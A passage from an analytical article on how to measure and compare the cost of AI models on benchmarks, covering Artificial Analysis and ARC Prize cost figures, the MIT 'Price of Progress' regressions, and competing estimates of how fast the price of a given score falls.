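| GPT-4o | $0.17 | $14.07 | $0.96 | $14.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.17 | $14.57 | $0.21 | $3.41 |
| o1 | $0.22 | $8.07 | $0.90 | $2.85 |
| o3-mini | $0.11 | $8.18 | $0.76 | $2.03 |

Reasoning models were worth their higher cost on difficult mathematics. Their availability lowered the frontier cost on AIME by 81%, while lightweight models, priced below $1 per million tokens, lowered it by 0.2%. On two-digit addition, which nearly every model can do, o1 cost about 400 times as much as the small Llama 3.1 8B. Erol and colleagues conclude that large models suit knowledge questions, though o1 and o3-mini were cheaper than any large model on GPQA Diamond. On MATH-500, the part of the frontier cost that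 was still falling halved about every 2.6 months.

These dollar figures depend heavily on the experts' fees. The figure for GPT-4o mini is $14.67 per AIME problem, but an answer of several thousand tokens from that model costs well under a cent. Nearly all of the $14.67 must therefore be the expert's pay for problems that the model couldn't solve. If the true fee were half the estimate, the weak models' cost per problem would fall by almost half.

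Erol and colleagues also found that taking a majority vote among three or four answers didn't lower the cost on any of the six benchmarks. They read this as evidence that such techniques rarely justify their cost, but the result follows from how the measure is calculated. With k votes, the customer pays for k attempts, so the cost is kC. The vote can be right only if at least one attempt is right, which has a probability of at most kR. The cost per success is therefore at least kC ÷ kR, which is C ÷ R, the cost without voting. The measure assumes that every customer can recognise a right answer, and such a customer doesn't need a vote. Someone who can't check the answer might gladly pay three times as much for a more reliable one.

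In a technique called TALE-EP, the model first predicts how many tokens it will need and then answers within that budget. This lowered the cost by 67% on GSM8K and 50% on GPQA Diamond, but by only 0.2% on MATH-500.

The idea of a human fallback also helps with the invented models. If the model gets one try at each task and a person does whatever it fails, then

cost of a finished task = cost per task + (1 − score) × person's fee

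With a failure fee of $1, Medium at low effort is cheapest, at $0.75 per finished task. With a $20 fee, the cheapest is Large at medium effort ($7.40), and with a $100 fee, it is Large at high effort ($25). Expensive models therefore make sense where failures are expensive, which neither points per dollar nor cost per task can show, although someone still has to notice the failures.

### How Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task

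When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June, it divided the total cost of running its Intelligence Index by the number of tasks. The current definition, in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, is a weighted average:

cost per task = sum over benchmarks of (weight in the index × average cost of one of its tasks)

The weights matter a lot because the benchmarks vary so much in size. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one of the nine benchmarks has 3,000 factual questions, and another has 91 business tasks, each drawing on a project with thousands of source files. Each benchmark counts for 15% of the index. In a plain average over all tasks, the factual questions would make up 58% of the total and the business tasks less than 2%, so the result would mostly reflect the price of short answers.

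The company multiplies prices by the token counts that each seller reports, which accounts for differences between tokenizers. It uses live measurements of each model's typical cache hit rate instead of the rate from the company's own test run, so the published cost is partly an estimate of what an ordinary customer would pay. For open-weight models, it can use the median price across the many hosts that sell them.

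Costs per task, like scores, can be compared only within one version of the index. The October 2026 revision raised measured costs even though token prices did not rise. The cost of Fable 5.1 at max effort rose from $3.76 a task on an earlier version to $13.04 on version 5, and that of GPT-6 Astra rose from $3.26 to $6.24. Version 5 added tests in which agents change real software projects and carry out scientific research, and these probably use more tokens than the tests it dropped.

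Within version 5, the last few points were very expensive. In October, Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 points for $10.04 per task and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55 points for $1.27, both at max effort. The fixed-score price at 55 points was therefore at most $1.27, and Opus 5.5 cost about eight times as much for three more points. At low effort, Opus 5.5 scored 35 for 98 cents, so a customer who could spend about $1.30 per task would get 20 more points from Sol. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of Astra's cost, or roughly 94 cents per task.

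The index is only partly a success rate, so dividing $10.04 by 0.58 does not give a cost per success. The index also includes credit for not inventing facts and a rating, which the company rescales, from head-to-head comparisons of business documents.

A day after OpenAI's results, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported a striking comparison on the company's separate index of coding agents:

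| Model (effort) | Coding agent score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (extra high) | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (extra high) | 58 | $15.47 |

Neon matched Fable 5.2 at 44% of the cost. But each model ran in its own company's coding tool, Google's Antigravity or Anthropic's Claude Code, so the difference reflects both the model and the tool. The table also gives only one score and cost per model. If Fable 5.2 scored 57 at a lower effort setting for $8, most of Neon's advantage would disappear. Ruling that out would require the full curves of score against cost. On the broader Intelligence Index, Neon scored 61 at $6.44 per task and Fable 5.2 scored 65 at $26.54, so the extra four points cost about $20 per task.

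The coding index had also changed shortly before. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Opus 5.5 a coding score of 62 and Carbon, Neon's predecessor, 59. By November both scores were four points lower, apparently because the index had switched to newer versions of its component tests. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* now averages three tests, with three attempts at each task.

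Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* tracks a fixed-score price over time: the cost per task at fixed levels of capability. It defines those levels on a separate Progress Index, designed to put models from different periods on one scale, so revising the main index need not make the series inconsistent.

### ARC Prize's record of score and cost

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, has kept the longest well-known record of scores plotted against costs. The record began after critics objected that the benchmark set no limit on spending. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 preview had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in an efficient mode and 87.5% with about 172 times the compute.

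OpenAI wasn't selling o3 yet, so any dollar figure depended on an assumed price. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives about $200 per task for the efficient mode, using the price of o1-pro, and $3,400 for the expensive mode. These figures can't both use the same price, because the expensive mode used 172 times as much compute, which would put it at $34,400 per task. The $3,400 figure implies that the efficient mode cost only about $20. Estimates for the same run therefore differ by a factor of ten, depending on the price assumed. A year later, GPT-5.2 reached a similar score for about $12 per task, largely because it ran far fewer attempts in parallel.

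By then ARC Prize had released a harder test, ARC-AGI-2. o3's efficient mode scored an estimated 4% on it, although at least two ordinary people had solved each task. The foundation's annual contest is a fixed-budget test with a limit of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry scored 24% for 20 cents a task. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later scored 77.1% for 96 cents a task, compared with 31.1% for its predecessor.

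*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 contest, whose results came out in December, reached 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier. The contest strictly limits computing, so larger budgets alone probably don't explain the rise. However, specialised entries can improve in ways that general models don't, and contestants may have learned from the previous year's open-source winners.

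The current test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. Here more effort can cost less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost of the whole test at each setting, with two harnesses:

| Effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
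| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

At higher effort, Astra finished the games in fewer moves and so made fewer calls to the model. With the standard harness, raising the effort setting therefore lowered the cost. The max setting cost less and scored higher than the other three, so it is the only point on the frontier.

The harness mattered even more than the effort. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, while the other preserves its reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. At max effort, switching from the standard harness to the other raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third, with the same model and token prices. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026)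 makes the same case for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a gain reflects a better method, but it comes from the software around the model.

Published figures are sometimes revised. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after Astra's launch. Results also depend on the set of tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a July entry that scored 100% for $2,986 on the public demonstration games, which the entry's designers could study in advance.

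ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* draws a line through a model's results at different effort settings, so readers can see where extra spending stops helping. According to its notes, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Every Astra run in the table cost more than that, yet ARC Prize's announcement shows Astra on the leaderboard, so the foundation evidently made an exception. Enforcing the limit would have removed the best results and made the record the best score within a fixed budget.

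### Dollars, tokens, operations, energy or time

Even with one test and one harness, the answer can depend on the unit. This is how Neon at extra high effort compares with Carbon at high effort on the Intelligence Index, where Neon scored 61 and Carbon 60:

| Unit, per task | Carbon | Neon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars at standard prices | $7.76 | $6.44 | −17% |
| Dollars at Carbon's launch discount | $3.88 | $6.44 | +66% |
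| Output tokens | – | – | about +15% |
| Time | 36 minutes | 21 minutes | about −40% |

Google sold Carbon at half price until the end of November, but Artificial Analysis used the standard price for its main comparison. A customer with access to both models would have paid less for Carbon that month and less for Neon in December. The discounted price is the right measure of what customers paid during the sale, but neither price shows whether the technology improved. Neon wrote more than Carbon, and cost less at the standard price only because Google charged less per token for it. The shorter time comes from faster output, about 110 tokens a second against 57, which could reflect a smaller model or a different way of serving it.

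Token counts don't change when a seller offers a discount. They work well for comparing one model at several budgets, because each token costs about the same to produce. They can mislead in comparisons between models, since a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had models on the frontier for dollar cost in November, but Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was the only model from outside OpenAI on the frontier for output tokens. This suggests that Meta's models are competitive on cost because their tokens are cheap, rather than because their answers are short. Counting only output tokens also leaves out input tokens, which make up most of the tokens in agentic work.

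The number of computing operations is closer to what "compute" means in arguments about progress. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of active weights, but only for open-weight models. The count also leaves out the time chips spend reading weights from memory. Erdil estimates that, for this reason, DeepSeek-V3 costs more to serve than Llama 3 70B despite needing fewer operations.

Energy use includes memory reads and excludes the seller's margin, but it also excludes the rent on the chips. Researchers can measure it on their own hardware, though only for models they can download, and the result depends on the chip and how many users share it. Elapsed time matters most to someone waiting for an answer, but a developer can shorten it by running many agents at once, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes proof.

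Dollars are therefore the right unit for a buyer. A researcher separating better methods from greater spending needs a count of computing operations, but will usually have to settle for token counts and prices reported separately. Evaluators can help both groups by publishing the number of input, cached, reasoning and answer tokens for each run, along with the prices they used and the date. Readers could then recalculate Carbon's cost after its discount ended, or the cost of o3's run at another price.

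Evaluators should also publish results for every effort setting they tested, because labels such as "high" have no fixed meaning. When Willison (2026) had Gemini 4 Hydrogen draw a pelican on a bicycle, moving from high to extra high raised the output from 5,311 tokens to 31,477 and the cost from 4 cents to 24. A table that listed Hydrogen only at its top setting would hide this sixfold difference in cost.

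Publishing the cost and outcome of every attempt at each task, including failures, would also help. Readers could then calculate the cost per success for each task instead of dividing by an average. They could also see whether an expensive model solved new tasks or only solved the old ones more often. The same file should include the harness, the number of attempts and any feedback given during the run.

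## How much benchmark progress remains when spending is held fixed

*The Price of Progress* (first published in November 2025, revised in March 2026) estimates how fast benchmark scores would have risen if the cost of running the models had stayed the same. Few evaluators publish token counts and prices together, so Gundlach and colleagues had to combine them. Epoch AI had logged how many input, output, reasoning and cached tokens each model used on its benchmarks. Artificial Analysis had listed token prices, and the Internet Archive had saved old copies of those pages. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of running each model through a whole benchmark.

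The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and OTIS Mock AIME. For each model, the MIT group used the lowest price any host offered. They added a data point when that price fell, so GPQA has 138 points from 93 models and SWE-bench has 21 points from 19. They left out price increases, which they think mostly happen when cheap hosts drop an old model. Keeping only the cuts biases the data somewhat toward falling prices, mainly for open-weight models, since closed models almost never changed price.

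The SWE-bench costs are less certain than the others. Cached tokens make up a large part of them, but the archived pages don't list past cache prices, so the group used current prices.

### The cost of a given score

The first regression fits one equation to each benchmark:

ln(cost) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × time in years

The logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 68%. β2 measures how the cost changes each year among models with the same score. On GPQA it is about −1.67, and e^1.67 is 5.3, so the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5.3 each year.

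The group ran the regression on all models and on the cost-performance frontier. Here, a model is on the frontier unless an earlier one scored higher for less money. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year, with 90% confidence intervals:

| Benchmark | Frontier, all models | Frontier, open-weight only | All models | All open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) |
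| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | – | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) | – |

The headline result, a five- to tenfold annual fall in price, comes from the first column. The SWE-bench interval is so wide that it includes a price rise, and the group calls that trend uncertain in its workshop abstract.

Costs fell faster on the frontier than among all models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is because many developers were optimising for something other than cost, such as speed. The selection rule probably contributes too, since the earliest models join the frontier with little competition, while later ones have to beat earlier models on cost or score. Even if each new model's cost were drawn at random from an unchanging range, the lowest cost so far would still fall as developers released more models. Customers would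 still save money, but part of the saving would come from the number of releases rather than better technology.

The rate at which costs fall also varies widely within a single benchmark. When the group sorted models by GPQA score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest score range and 1.7-fold in the lowest. For scores between 40% and 60%, prices dropped suddenly among closed models but not among open-weight ones. The group takes this as a sign of competition.

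### From cheaper scores to better algorithms

To isolate algorithmic progress, the MIT group starts with open-weight models on the frontier, because competition between hosts should keep their prices close to cost. Among these models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA and 4.7 on AIME. Some of that drop came from better chips. The group assumes that the same computing costs 30% less each year, so it divides both factors by 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. That leaves 3.2 on GPQA and 3.3 on AIME, or "around 3×" a year.

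The divisor is open to question. The title of the Epoch AI analysis that the group cites says that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, and dividing by 1.30 would leave about 3.5. In newer data on chip sales from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI found an improvement of 49% a year, which would leave 3.1, a small difference. But the rate in the newer data was uneven. Performance per dollar improved by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Most of the study's data fall in the second period, and dividing by two would leave only 2.3. Two is probably too large a divisor, since hosts keep using older chips after they buy new ones.

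The choice of models matters much more. Across all open-weight models, the price of reaching a given GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than expected from better hardware alone. Adjusting for hardware lowers the factor to 0.85, which would mean the typical open-weight model was getting less efficient. The threefold figure therefore applies only to the open-weight models that offered the best value when they came out.

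The group says its figure resembles the result of *Intelligence per Watt*, an experimental study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency with the hardware held fixed. But that gain accumulated over two years, from 2023 to 2025, which is about 1.8-fold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post, accepts the threefold figure and argues that distillation explains most of it. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which then reach scores that used to require a bigger model. The post argues that better serving engineering is unlikely to sustain such a trend, because chip utilization can't exceed 100% and storing a weight takes at least one bit. It doesn't measure how much distillation contributed. If this explanation is right, holding the customer's bill fixed does not hold the industry's spending fixed, because someone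 has to keep paying to train the large models.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the GPQA figure, whose 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 comes from 35 data points, in a model of whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or more human researchers. Research kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, but the result depended heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. The share was zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

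### Scores with and without a control for cost

The second approach turns the regression around and asks how fast scores rose. It compares two equations:

logit(score) = a + b × time
logit(score) = a + b × time + c × log10(cost)

In the first, b is the yearly improvement whatever the models cost. In the second, b is the improvement among models that cost the same. If b shrinks when cost enters the equation, some of the improvement went together with higher costs. (The study's table doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but natural logarithms would contradict the first regression, so it must be 10.)

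These are the results for models on the cost-performance frontier. The last two columns translate b into the score that a benchmark result of 50% would become after one year:

| Benchmark | b without cost | b with cost | 50% becomes, any cost | 50% becomes, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 79% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 75% | 71% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 93% | 90% |

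On GPQA, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones grew 3.7-fold a year overall, but only twofold at constant cost. Controlling for cost removes 48% of the trend on GPQA, 19% on SWE-bench and 15% on AIME.

It would be easy to conclude that spending does little for competition mathematics, but the coefficients suggest the opposite. When the two equations use the same data, the drop in b follows an identity:

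b without cost − b with cost = c × (yearly growth of log10(cost))

On GPQA, c is 0.57, so the drop of 0.62 implies that costs in the sample grew about 12-fold a year (1.09 powers of ten). On AIME, c is 1.5 and the drop is 0.40, so costs only about doubled each year. Spending seems to have mattered less on AIME because it grew less, even though a tenfold higher cost went with a rise from 50% to 82% on AIME and only from 50% to 64% on GPQA.

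The group also plotted the best AIME and SWE-bench scores available under various spending limits, and the limits made a modest difference. In one case, a model costing 10 cents matched the AIME score that a $1 model had achieved three months earlier. That pace was exceptional, since at the study's average rate for AIME, a tenfold price drop takes about 11 months.

### Why records get more expensive as prices fall

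Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't conflict with the falling prices, because a new record is a different and harder score. Suppose the record is 60% and costs $10. A year later, prices at a given score have fallen fivefold, and someone has set a new record:

| Score | Cost this year | Cost next year |
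|---|---|---|
| 60% | $10 (the record) | $2 |
| 80% | not for sale | $30 (the record) |

The record costs three times as much as before, while matching last year's record costs 80% less. Reaching 80% instead of 60% now costs 15 times as much, so the price fall offsets only part of the difference:

growth in the record's cost = extra cost of the higher score ÷ yearly price fall = 15 ÷ 5 = 3

If prices fell by the same factor and the record's cost grew 18-fold, the new record would have to cost 90 times as much as the old one when both are priced on the same day.

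Most models neither set records nor are the cheapest at their level of performance. Across all the models that Epoch AI ran on SWE-bench Verified, the average cost of a run rose only about 1.1-fold a year, although a single run of some models cost thousands of dollars.

### How far the regressions support the conclusion

The study also fits the same two equations to all models and to record-setters alone:

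| Benchmark and sample | Data points | b without cost | b with cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, frontier | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | −48% |
| GPQA, all models | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 | −39% |
| GPQA, record-setters | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| SWE-bench, frontier | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | −19% |
| SWE-bench, all models | 21 | 0.83 | 0.81 | −2% |
| SWE-bench, record-setters | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −23% |
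| AIME, frontier | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | −15% |
| AIME, all models | 109 | 2.60 | 2.00 | −23% |
| AIME, record-setters | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 | +32% |

People who say that progress was bought have the record-setting models in mind, but on GPQA, controlling for those models' cost does not change measured progress, so cost seems to explain none of it. This is surprising because the record-setters' cost probably rose fastest on GPQA. The identity gives their cost growth as about threefold a year on AIME and sixfold on SWE-bench, so the 18-fold figure presumably belongs to GPQA.

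Selection may explain the null result among the seven record-setting models. A cheap model joins this group only if it is good enough to set a record despite its low cost, while an expensive one can join by narrowly beating the old record. That weakens the link between cost and score within the group, even if any given developer needed the extra spending to set its record. Time alone also explains 97% of the variation among these models, which leaves almost nothing for cost to explain. The null result therefore doesn't show that the records would have been set without the extra spending. But the claim that half of GPQA progress was associated with higher spending does rest on the frontier models and the full sample, not the record-holders.

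The study's headline percentages (48% for GPQA, 12% for SWE-bench and 14% for AIME) blur this distinction. They compare record-setters without the cost control to frontier models with it (1.00 against 0.68, 1.00 against 0.89, and 2.50 against 2.20). Because both the sample and the control change, the comparison can't show which made the difference. The percentages also use the smaller number as their base. On GPQA, 1.00 is about 48% more than 0.68, allowing for rounding, but 0.68 is 32% less than 1.00, so reading the 48% as the share of the record trend that disappears at constant cost overstates that share by half. By coincidence, the like-for-like comparison on the frontier also gives 48%.

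SWE-bench provides only weak evidence for or against an effect of spending. Its frontier trend has a standard error of 0.57 without the cost control and 0.33 with it, both larger than the 0.21 drop between the two estimates. For record-setting models on SWE-bench and AIME, the second equation estimates three parameters from five data points. Even the larger samples contain less information than their size suggests, because some of the points are the same model at different prices, and the regressions treat them as independent.

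A more basic problem is that the costs were not randomly assigned. A developer with an excellent model can charge a higher markup, and controlling for cost then removes some progress that had nothing to do with computing. Errors in the cost data have the opposite effect, because they make c too small and the estimate of progress over time too large. The regressions also assume that a tenfold increase in spending helped as much in early 2024 as in late 2025, although reasoning models make better use of long answers than their predecessors did. The equation has no term for this interaction, so the effect is split between time and cost in a way that has no clear meaning.

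Better methods explain only part of the improvement that remains at constant cost. A dollar also buys more computing each year. If computing per dollar rises 1.43-fold a year, as the group assumes, that accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.68 on GPQA, and a yearly doubling would account for 0.17. Lower markups would account for some more. Developers also spent more on training in these years, which can raise a model's score without raising the customer's bill.

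McFadyen and colleagues (2026) avoided the selection problem experimentally, by changing the budget while keeping the model the same. They warn that weak gains on a benchmark may reflect their protocol, and that other tools or another way of spending the same budget might have produced larger gains.

### Evidence from 2026 models

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the price of reaching a given score fell 13-fold per year, while Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Neither finding shows how much scores would have risen at a constant cost.

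The closest check on that question comes from a narrow field, analog circuits. *Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) tested 73 models released between May 2024 and November 2026 on 50 questions. Each model answered every question three times at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Luna graded the answers. The best score rose from 29% to 98%. Nearly 90% of the improvement came before the full reference answers became public, so most of it can't be due to training on those answers.

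This is what all 150 answers cost with the cheapest model at each level:

| Score | When a model first reached it | November 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2.41 (December 2025) | $0.22 | 11-fold |
| 70% | $2.41 (December 2025) | $0.93 | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | $19.27 (February 2026) | $2.73 | 7.1-fold |
| 90% | $79.33 (June 2026) | $4.77 | 17-fold |

The table shows both halves of the MIT group's finding. In the first column of costs, 60% and 70% cost the same to reach first, because one model passed both, but 80% and 90% each cost more, with a 33-fold rise between December and June. Across each row, the level then became cheaper to reach, though at very different speeds. The cost fell 2.6-fold in 11 months at one level and 17-fold in five months at another. All the costs use prices from 10 November 2026, so the table understates the fall if a seller had already cut an older model's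 price by then.

However, the cost of achieving a record score did not keep rising. Gemini 4 Carbon, which holds the top score of 98%, cost roughly $28, about a third of what it cost Claude Fable 5 to pass 90%. But Carbon's answers used roughly 3.5 times as many tokens as those from Gemini 4 Argon, which costs the same per token.

The saving on individual answers is much smaller. Zhang and colleagues looked at questions that models had answered with full credit both before 2026 and since July. The median cost of such an answer fell only from 5.2 cents to 3.9, because cheaper models could now answer correctly. Within each question, however, the cost rose because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

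In the same data, the best score available for $3 rose from between 70% and 80% in December 2025 to about 88% in November 2026. If the starting point was 75% and no model at any price did better at the time, a customer with $3 gained 13 points while the record rose by 23, so roughly 56% of the progress was available without spending more. On the logit scale that the MIT group uses, the share is only 30%, because it gives much more weight to the last few points below 100%.

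*Razavi-Bench* has only 50 questions and its top model scores close to the maximum, so it can't settle which figure is the better guide. Because every model ran at its highest effort setting, the results also don't show whether any would have scored as well for less money at a lower one. But Zhang and colleagues have published every answer and grade, so anyone could fit the two equations to all 73 models and check whether b shrinks when cost is included.

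## How fast the price of a given score falls, and why estimates disagree

Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, but other estimates range from 7% to as much as 900-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because prices fall faster for some tasks than for others, but much of the disagreement arises because studies measure the price of different things and follow different models.

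### The price per token

The 900-fold figure comes from a March 2025 study by Epoch AI. The study set milestones on six benchmarks, such as the original GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, and tracked the cheapest model that matched each one as new models came out. It then fitted a line to the logarithm of the price per million tokens. Matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and 12 cents in December 2024. The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, although those two prices alone imply a 27-fold annual drop.

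In the data, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell most slowly, by about ninefold a year. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell fastest, from $7.50 in May 2024 to 12 cents seven months later. That is a 62-fold fall, and it would reach roughly 900-fold only if the fitted line continued for a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

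In all three examples, the 12-cent model was Microsoft's Phi 4, which set the final price on nine of the study's 21 lines. Without it, the cheapest match for GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond would have been Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 18 cents in February 2025. Calculated from the first and last prices, the yearly fall for that match is about 1,200-fold with Phi 4 and 160-fold without it. If Phi 4's scores overstate its ability, then one model's inflated scores account for much of the speed of the price decline the study found.

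Price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of using a reasoning model. If a new model has a lower price per token but uses far more tokens to reach the same score, a per-token study records a fall even when the customer pays more. This mattered less in early 2025, because none of the models on Epoch AI's trend lines were reasoning models. Epoch AI checked six cost trends and found that the cost of running whole evaluations had fallen about as fast as token prices, according to a quotation on the blog Simian Words. But Denain has since written for Epoch AI that the study isn't ideal evidence, because it doesn't account for reasoning models or for tasks where longer answers help.

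The error can also go the other way. In Denain's FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed only about 12% as many output tokens as o4-mini at high effort to reach the same score. Denain estimates that the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold over eight months, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much. A study of per-token prices for these two models would have recorded a rise, even though the cost of reaching the same score fell at a rate of about fivefold a year.

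### The price per question

Roodman avoids this problem by measuring the cost of answering a whole question. The September 2026 study covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and looks for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date. The search includes different reasoning settings and token budgets, so it can pick a strong model at low effort when that is cheaper than a weak one at high effort.

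Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise the results:

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13-fold |
| Game-based puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| When a model first reaches the score | 66% | 75-fold |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

A 47% fall leaves 53% of the price, and four such quarters leave 0.53⁴, or about 8%, which is a 13-fold fall.

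The last two rows give the rate of decline at a particular moment, so the price of a new score doesn't fall 75-fold in its first year. If the rate slows evenly on a logarithmic scale, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year and another ninefold in the second. A study that mostly tracks new records will therefore find a faster fall than one that tracks old ones.

Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. Release order may also contribute, because the first model to reach a score is often a large one that was never meant to be cheap, and a smaller version may follow within weeks. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a 2025 blog post, gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini, which came out together. If o1-preview had come out a day earlier, the data would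 have shown a huge price drop in one day.

Prices also don't fall smoothly. TechSpot (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. An estimate made just before the drop would have shown a much slower fall than one made just after.

Roodman and Bye's comparison of AI with older technologies is less certain than the 13-fold average. They estimate that AI has become cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing and six times as fast as computing. But the detailed AI data begin in 2023, and according to TechSpot, the computing series ends in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973. The comparison is therefore between a few years of AI prices and decades of prices for older technologies, which may have fallen just as fast for short periods.

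### Checking the GPQA example

Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. They write that OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025, that o3 could reach this score for 30 cents a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 just under 18 months later. The price fell 725-fold. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) and TechSpot both repeat the January date.

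The date looks wrong for o3. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on 31 January 2025 and the full o3 in April. The price records Zhu collected fit this, since they first list o3-mini in February. If Roodman and Bye meant o3-mini, only the name is wrong, and the price fell at least 80-fold a year. If they meant o3, the fall took about 15 months, and the price fell at least 170-fold a year.

Either way, the example isn't typical. At the study's average rate, a price falls only 47-fold in 18 months.

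The new price is also surprisingly low. At $1 per million output tokens, $0.0004 would pay for only 400 tokens, even if input tokens were free. So either Luna's tokens cost much less than that, or it answered graduate-level science questions with very little reasoning. A much better model might be able to do that, but so might one that had been trained on the questions, since GPQA has been public since 2023.

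Tabarrok takes the example as a sign that a given level of intelligence needs far less spending on inference, and that open-weight models are therefore less of a threat to the leading developers than they appear. The first conclusion is reasonable for questions like those in GPQA. But a smaller markup or a larger subsidy can also lower the price, so the computing required may have fallen by less than the 725-fold drop in price.

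### The same data, fitted three ways

Even when two analysts agree on the data, they can get very different rates. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) tracks the cheapest model at each level of accuracy on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, and on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises. It fits a line in three ways, which differ in whether they treat the scatter in the data as error in the cost, in the date or in both. The post gives the results as halving times. Converting them to yearly rates makes the disagreement much easier to see:

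| Where the fit places the error | WeirdML halving time | Fall per year | Aider Polyglot halving time | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2.37 months | 33-fold | 2.43 months | 31-fold |
| Both | 1.99 months | 65-fold | 1.41 months | 365-fold |
| Date | 1.67 months | 146-fold | 1.03 months | 3,200-fold |

The headline figure of two months comes from the middle row. The top row is probably the safer choice, because release dates are known almost exactly and the two benchmarks agree there. The post's own example shows an even slower fall, about 21-fold a year. GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per WeirdML task in June 2023, and two years later Llama 3.3 70B could match its score for 0.14 cents.

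### A price index for the whole market

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, instead measures how prices changed across the whole market for text and code models. The study joins 21,024 list prices, many of them from archived web pages, to benchmark scores for 782 models. Its main results cover January 2025 to July 2026.

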